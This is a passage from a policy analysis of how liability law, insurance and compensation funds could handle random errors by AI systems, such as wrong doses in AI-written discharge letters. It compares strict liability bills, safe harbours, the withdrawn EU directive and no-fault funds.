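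Cyber insurance is the obvious comparison for AI, and cyber insurers have a mixed record as regulators. For years they relied heavily on questionnaires that revealed little about a firm's security. After a surge in ransomware attacks around 2020 caused heavy losses, they raised prices, cut coverage limits and began to require precautions such as a second proof of identity at login.

Cyber insurers have been worse at learning from attacks. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that the lawyers who manage the response to a breach, often chosen from an insurer's list, may tell investigators not to write a full report because an opposing lawyer could obtain it. Manufacturers are also tempted to avoid written reports when a recall might bring lawsuits. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers require a structured report before they settle a major claim, which would help if the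 insurers also shared the findings.

Trout examines when insurance reduces harm overall. Moral hazard makes insured firms less careful, but premiums, inspections and policy conditions can make them more careful. The net effect depends on whether there is a problem for the insurer to correct and whether the insurer is able and willing to correct it. For example, a firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it could cause, or too optimistic about its own product. The insurer's ability and willingness to correct such problems vary with the type of risk, policyholder, insurer and market.

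Trout thinks regulation by insurers is most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers, and much less promising for small risks and product accidents, where customers already put pressure on the seller. Trout favours a single specialised insurer to cover leading AI developers' catastrophic losses, ideally one the developers own jointly, and thinks this would require a government mandate.

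Most random errors are small, so on this analysis insurers would add little to what liability and customers already do. A start-up that cannot pay for the harm from even a few wrong doses is an exception. Patients also have less influence than customers, because the hospital chooses the software. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, but says the company did not fund the paper.

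### Test scores in place of claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with Trout as lead author, argues that this will not work for AI agents because the length of the tasks they can finish alone doubles about every four months. By the time claims arrive, they will concern older technology. The report proposes using scores from performance tests as "quasi-actuarial" data, much as a cyber insurer might hire people to try to break into a customer's network. Insurers would also adjust the premium based on the safeguards around a system.

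The co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. Many, like Trout, work for companies that could profit from a larger market.

Trout and colleagues also claim that agents' capability is improving faster than their reliability, and the tests by Rabanser and colleagues support this. The evidence that the worst losses are growing is weaker. The report contrasts an invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But many more people now use AI, so more severe cases would appear even if each use were no riskier than before.

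Test scores can help insurers set prices only if the test is large enough. Suppose an insurer thinks a dosing assistant is equally likely to make 10 or 30 harmful errors per million uses, each costing $500,000.

| Evidence | Chance that the lower rate is right | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | $10.00 |
| 1,000 trials without an error | 50.5% | $9.95 |
| 100,000 trials without an error | 88% | $6.19 |

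A test of 1,000 tasks, which is large for an AI benchmark, would lower the expected loss by five cents. Even the larger test helps only if its trials resemble the hospital's real patients and the developer has not tuned the model to pass it. Test scores are more informative about common errors, which performance guarantees already cover.

Claims data rarely show whether a system's warnings identify its own errors, but an insurer could test for this and reward it. The insurer could use easier tasks with more frequent failures, though the warnings might work less well on rare ones. It would then have to make sure that the hospital acted on the warnings.

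### How the contract counts an error

A performance contract can favour System A or System B, depending on when it counts an error. If it counts every wrong dose the software recommends, B has 30 errors per million uses and A has 10, so B costs more to insure. If it counts only wrong doses that reach a patient after a pharmacist has checked the flagged ones, B has three and A still has 10. If the insurer pays $500,000 per error, the expected payout per million uses falls from $15 million to $1.5 million for B and stays at $5 million for A.

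The guarantees Mosaic describes compare the model's own predictions with real outcomes, so they would favour A. Silent policies cost the same for both systems, and an exclusion removes cover for both. Some insurers may be moving towards contracts that would favour B. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The Insuraviews presenters expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and an auditor can check. If an insurer also required pharmacists to check every flagged dose, a hospital would have to buy a system with useful flags to get the cover.

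## Proposed rules: strict liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds

An insurer can make a hospital check System B's flags only if the hospital wants that insurer's cover, but legislators could change the rules for everyone. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts the options into ordinary liability, immunity for firms that accept oversight, and funds that pay victims without deciding who was at fault.

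Each proposal can be judged on whether it compensates victims of random errors, whether developers gain by making errors rarer, and whether they gain by making errors predictable by case, so that users know which outputs to check. Negligence law does badly on all three once a developer has taken due care. The relaxed foreseeability test that Abungu proposes would not change this, because a patient would still have to prove carelessness.

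### Liability based on the reason for a failure

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes basing liability on why the system failed. Developers would have to prioritize provenance, the ability to trace how they built the system and from what.

Suppose the letter-writing model keeps giving the wrong dose of one drug. The records might show that the developer trained it on an outdated list of medicines, or that the hospital switched off a dose check. A court could then decide who should pay without asking whether anyone could have foreseen the error in this letter. Looking for the cause could also make later errors predictable, since an outdated list affects every letter that mentions the drug.

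The approach is harder to apply when the model simply drew an unlikely digit. The reason for that error is that the developer let the model choose words partly at random. If this is enough for liability, the result is close to strict liability, and if it isn't, victims of random errors get nothing. Other errors may have no reason that a court could use. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think the main legal difficulties come from AI's unpredictability and lack of causality, more than from systems that keep learning after release. Even complete records of how a developer built a model may therefore not explain a particular output.

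Good records can also be used against the firm that keeps them, as Guidant's letter to doctors was. Developers would have a reason to keep few records unless the law required record-keeping or let courts hold missing records against them.

### Strict liability bills

The most detailed federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify every AI system as a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines AI broadly enough to include software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the bill would apply to the two dosing assistants.

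The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The victim would still have to show a defect. For a faulty design, this means proving that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, as under the malfunction doctrine. The bill does not settle whether one wrong dose in 10,000 letters is a defect, and most claims over random errors would depend on that.

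The bill would also do little to make users act on warnings. A hospital that used the software as intended would normally be liable under the bill only if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A patient could still sue a careless pharmacist under state law, but the bill has no rule reducing the developer's share of liability when a user ignored a flag. If patients sued only developers, pharmacists would have little reason to check System B's flags, and System A would again be the better product to sell.

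Durbin and Hawley's bill has gained some support but made little progress. PolicyRisk lists Senators Peter Welch and Angus King as cosponsors since March 2026, and Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as its latest action. Among the AI bills that Steptoe (2026) tracks, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, had become law by August. Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

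Representative Lori Trahan went further in October 2026 with the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Targeted News Service lists as a discussion draft. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. On that description, someone harmed by an agent's random error would not have to prove carelessness.

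A narrower bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would expose both developers and operators to civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability.

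The White House prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That describes strict liability, but existing law mostly requires proof of negligence or a defect. Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who favours a broad reading of foreseeability, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

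A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, which did not pass, would have made developers strictly liable to people other than users when an AI system did something that would be a tort if a human had done it. Courts usually treat a person's momentary slip as negligence, so this rule would probably have covered an AI's wrong dose in a discharge letter. Federal law may limit what states can do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws, whereas the AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections.

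Model legislation for states often focuses on disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the largest general-purpose models strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months, so scattered errors might together qualify as a catastrophe.

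Suppose a general-purpose model writes discharge letters and causes one death per million letters. If courts counted unrelated deaths together, its developer would owe nothing under this bill in a year with 99 deaths, but would be liable for all 100 if one more patient died. The bill would therefore give developers a strong reason to prevent a few deaths when they were close to 100, but no reason when they were far below it. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat such models as products under state law. That would cover smaller harms, but victims would again have to prove a defect.

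### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose models, partly because it takes better account of benefits that developers do not capture. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefits it creates.

Suppose the letter-writing model causes $2 of expected harm per letter even with due care. The developer earns $1.50 a letter, and patients gain another $2 from getting home sooner, which the developer isn't paid for. Each letter leaves society $1.50 better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose 50 cents on it and stop selling. Under negligence, the developer would keep selling. If patients gained only 30 cents, it would still keep selling under negligence, even though each letter would leave society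 20 cents worse off.

The argument is most persuasive for models that are free to use or that people can download and adapt. It is weaker for software sold to hospitals, which can pay more for a product that saves them money. A government could also subsidise useful models directly, and developers would still have a reason to prevent errors.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but would have courts adopt a version of the malfunction doctrine. If a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, a victim could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A letter that gives ten times the right dose might qualify, although the developer could still try to convince the jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that government bodies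 or neutral experts must check developers' work before anyone is harmed. Ben-Shahar's work on recalls suggests that this disincentive exists under negligence as well as strict liability.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has a broader objection. American judges and juries greatly expanded product liability in the twentieth century, mostly without a vote in any legislature. Ball fears they could do the same to AI and slow an industry that grew quickly because software makers were rarely liable. Lawsuits also give a few people very large sums and many people nothing. Ball would rather have developers and business customers divide the risk by contract, possibly with AI systems negotiating the terms, in return for protection from lawsuits.

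Contracts have an advantage when errors are predictable. A hospital and System B's developer could agree that the developer pays for errors the system doesn't flag and the hospital pays when it ignores a flag. This division of liability makes B the better product to sell. The AI LEAD Act would ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so courts might have to decide whether such a term was reasonable.

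But patients do not sign these contracts, and neither did Ashley MacIsaac. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. Those terms would have to protect third parties as liability does now, because two firms negotiating a contract have little reason to offer outsiders generous compensation.

### Damages for disasters too large to insure

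Strict liability also loses its effect when the harm exceeds what a developer and its insurer could pay. Ball thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme risks rather than spend money on them.

Weil has proposed charging for these risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If a system caused harm that its developer could pay for, and the accident showed that the developer had also been running the risk of an uninsurable disaster, the court would add a sum for the disaster that did not happen. In its simplest form, the sum is

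D = q·U / p

where p is the chance of the smaller accident, q is the chance of the disaster and U is the part of the disaster's cost that nobody could pay. Suppose the smaller accident has a chance of 1 in 1,000, the disaster has a chance of 1 in a million, and U is $1 trillion. The extra damages are then $1 billion. Before either event, the developer expects to pay $1 million on average, which equals the expected harm that it would otherwise ignore.

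A court would find it hard to estimate q for a disaster that has never happened. It would also have to notice if a developer prevented small accidents without making the disaster less likely. If p fell by half and q did not change, the damages in each remaining case should double to $2 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule.

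Punitive damages of this kind would not help most victims of random errors, because an error such as a wrong digit in a discharge letter is little evidence of catastrophic risk. These victims would depend on ordinary strict liability, which Weil also supports for advanced AI. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance too, so that more victims could collect what courts award them.

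### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from certain claims if it meets a set standard. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig proposes a presumption that a firm responsible for an AI-based robot was negligent unless it monitored the robot, built in an emergency brake and kept supporting and patching the software. A firm that met these duties would be immune from claims such as product liability, and victims would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

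The ten patients harmed by System A each year would therefore get nothing from a developer that complied. The developer would gain by reaching the standard but not by exceeding it. Whether it gained by making errors predictable would depend on what the standard required. A duty to monitor would help, because someone who records failures may notice that most involve the same drug. Legislators could also require the developer to test its warnings and tell users what it found.

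Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from claims over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI in their work for clients. In return, developers would have to publish details of their models and tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes, so disclosing failures would protect developers rather than help people sue them.

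However, the developer would have to report only the failures it knew about, so a developer that tested very little would have a short list and the same immunity. Doctors and hospitals would remain liable for negligence. This would lead hospitals to favour System A, as the current rules do, because nobody can blame a pharmacist for ignoring a warning that A never gave.

### The AI Liability Directive

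In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, alongside new rules on defective products. The directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a firm refused, the court would have presumed that the firm had breached the relevant duty of care.

Another presumption concerned causation. The victim had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output caused the harm. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had, and the defendant could try to prove otherwise. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought this influence would be excessively difficult to prove.

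This rule could have helped the patient harmed by an AI system whose developer skipped a round of testing and let the system's error rate rise from 3 to 4 in 100,000. Under ordinary rules, that patient would probably lose. But a judge could have decided that a one-in-four chance that the skipped testing caused the error did not make it "reasonably likely". If judges had applied the rule to every such error, the developer would have paid for four errors for every one its carelessness caused.

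Under the directive, the victim of a careful developer's random error would still have received nothing. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) notes that opaque models make it hard to establish a breach of duty, and the directive left most of the burden of proving one with the victim. The disclosure rules might have rewarded firms for keeping good records, but only as proof that they had met the standard of care.

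In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the governments and the European Parliament. Businesses had argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, opposed the withdrawal and warned that victims would face different rules in each country. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

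### When the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gives victims of self-driving vehicles a simpler way to get compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, though they may receive less if they were partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

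An insurer is better able to pursue a claim against a manufacturer than an injured pedestrian is. It can pay for experts, wait years for a judgment and compare many crashes involving the same software. But it must still prove negligence or a defect. If a random error in a well-designed car caused the crash, the insurer bears the cost and passes it on in premiums. The manufacturer then benefits from fewer crashes mainly because cars that are cheaper to insure are easier to sell.

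The law also gives users a reason to heed warnings. The insurer owes nothing to a person in charge of the vehicle if the accident happened wholly because that person carelessly let it drive itself when this was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude an owner's own injuries if they happened because the owner failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer still pays an injured bystander, and can seek to recover the money from the owner.

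A similar rule for medical AI could make a hospital's insurer pay for every wrong dose. If premiums reflected each system's claims, hospitals that checked the flags would be willing to pay more for System B than for System A, just as they would if they were strictly liable themselves. System B's developer would then profit from making its errors predictable by case. To set such premiums, insurers would need to know both systems' error rates and whether pharmacists were checking the flags.

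Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. British drivers already had to buy motor insurance, so Parliament could add self-driving vehicles to an existing market. Many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, and a law requiring cover that no insurer offered would in effect ban the product. Rachum-Twaig also doubts that no-fault compulsory insurance suits AI-based robots, because insurers would struggle to set premiums and the robots would operate across national borders.

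### Insurance for AI legal advice

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) proposes insurance for people who use AI because they cannot afford a lawyer. In its example, an airline cancels Joe's $50 flight and refuses to refund him. A lawyer would charge $500 and an AI service $10, so only the AI makes a claim worthwhile. But if the AI invents a court decision, the judge may penalise Joe, who has no way to spot the mistake. Requiring a lawyer to check every document would remove the savings.

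Joe would need legal help he could not afford to sue the AI service successfully, and a small start-up might not be able to pay him even if he won. Amir and colleagues would therefore let users claim directly from the service's insurer. If an error led a court to dismiss a $5,000 claim, the insurer could pay the user in full and collect a $1,000 deductible from the service.

Suppose this happens once in every 1,000 uses. The expected loss is $5 per use, of which the service pays $1 through deductibles and the insurer pays $4. If the service halves its error rate, it immediately saves 50 cents per use. It saves another $2 only when the insurer lowers the premium, so its incentive to improve depends heavily on how quickly the insurer does so.

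Amir and colleagues want insurers to monitor AI legal services through audits, random samples and complaints, and to set different acceptable error rates for different tasks. Cover would begin with mistakes that are easy to identify, such as missed deadlines or filing in the wrong court, and expand later to legal analysis and strategy. The scheme would reward a service for learning which tasks it handles badly, since it could avoid them or send them to a lawyer. At first, though, people harmed by the least predictable errors would be the least likely to have cover. Even later, an insurer might find it hard to tell whether a client lost because of bad advice or a weak case.

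Insurance could become standard because regulators require it, because services fear lawsuits, or because customers prefer insured services. Amir and colleagues do not choose between these routes. A voluntary scheme would probably attract the more reliable services and leave customers of the less reliable ones unprotected.

### Compensation funds

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) propose a fund for people whose claims would fail in court or cost too much to pursue. They model it on the guarantee schemes that protect customers when a financial firm fails. The AI industry would pay for at least part of the fund, which would cover harm that was unforeseeable in the legal sense and supplement liability law. Erdélyi and Erdélyi reject strict liability as a general solution because they think it would punish innovation and avoid the problem of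 foreseeability rather than solve it.

Such a fund would help the ten patients harmed by System A, who have no negligence claim against anyone. Its effect on developers depends on how it raises money. Suppose ten developers of equal size pay into the fund, and one of them finds a way to prevent $13.5 million of claims a year, as System B's flags do when pharmacists check them.

| How the fund charges developers | What the improvement saves its developer each year |
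|---|---|
| A fixed levy per use | Nothing |
| A common levy that falls when total claims fall | $1.35 million |
| A levy based on each developer's own claims | $13.5 million |

Experience rating bases a firm's charges on its own claims. American workers' compensation insurance does this for larger employers, and the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace deaths would be at least a fifth higher without that insurance. Deposit insurance is another precedent. The United States charged all banks the same rate for it until 1993, then began to charge riskier banks more.

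Experience rating is less reliable for rare errors, because a small developer's levy would depend mostly on luck, as would payments under a guaranteed error rate. The fund could average several years of claims, but by then the developer might have replaced the model.

New Zealand largely separates compensation for injuries from financial incentives to prevent them. Its national accident scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment, including equipment failure, and patients generally cannot sue for compensation. A patient who took a wrong dose because of an AI-written letter would probably have a claim. But workers and taxpayers fund the cover for treatment injuries, so neither the hospital nor the developer would pay more into the scheme after an error.

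### The American vaccine programme

The best-known American fund for rare injuries is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines. People must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) barred lawsuits over a vaccine's design altogether.

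Claimants do not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a listed vaccination, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, claimants must prove causation. By 2025 the programme had accepted about 12,000 claims, dismissed about 13,000 and paid about $5.4 billion. In recent years it had compensated roughly one person per million doses distributed. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but many cases take years.

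A similar table could work for some AI errors, such as an overdose soon after a hospital sent out an AI-written letter with the wrong dose. A tumour that a program missed would be harder to list, because the harm may appear years later and even good programs miss some tumours.

The programme's funding provides little incentive to make vaccines safer. Manufacturers originally paid a tax that depended on the type of vaccine. They paid $4.56 a dose for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but 6 cents for the one against just diphtheria and tetanus, which led to far fewer claims. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. Even under the old tax, every manufacturer of a given type paid the same rate, so a firm that made its vaccine safer did not pay less. Pressure to improve vaccines has to come from regulators, doctors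 and parents.

The tax also does not encourage care among the people who could prevent some injuries. Shoulder injuries, which can happen when someone injects a vaccine too high on the arm, became the largest group of claims after officials added them to the table in 2017. Better technique would prevent many of them. But the programme protects vaccinators, as well as manufacturers, from most lawsuits, and the tax stays the same however carefully vaccinators inject.

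### The proposals compared

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that different uses of AI need different liability rules. Legislators could combine several of these proposals, but the table compares what each would do by itself when an AI system makes a random error despite its developer having taken due care.

| Proposal | Does the victim receive compensation? | Does the developer gain from rarer errors? | Does the developer gain from errors predictable by case? |
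|---|---|---|---|
| Liability based on the reason for the failure | Only if the reason counts against someone | Yes, for failures with such a reason | Partly, because tracing reasons can reveal patterns |
| AI LEAD Act | Only if a court finds a defect | Yes, for errors that courts treat as defects | Little, unless users must act on warnings |
| Strict liability for all harm | Yes, if the developer can pay | Yes | Little, unless users must act on warnings |
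| Strict liability for catastrophes only | Only if total harm reaches the threshold | Only near or above the threshold | Only near or above the threshold |
| Weil's punitive damages | No extra help with ordinary errors | Yes, for accidents that signal a possible disaster | Partly, if it helps prevent those accidents |
| Safe harbour | No | Only up to the standard | Only if the standard requires it |
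| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | No | Only up to due care | Little |
| Insurer pays first | Yes | Yes, if premiums reflect each system's record | Yes, if premiums also reflect users' checks |
| Insurance for AI legal advice | Yes, for the errors covered | Yes, as premiums adjust | Partly, if it avoids or refers risky tasks |
| Fund with a flat levy | Yes | No | No |
| Fund with experience rating | Yes | Yes, but luck affects small developers | Only if users act on warnings |
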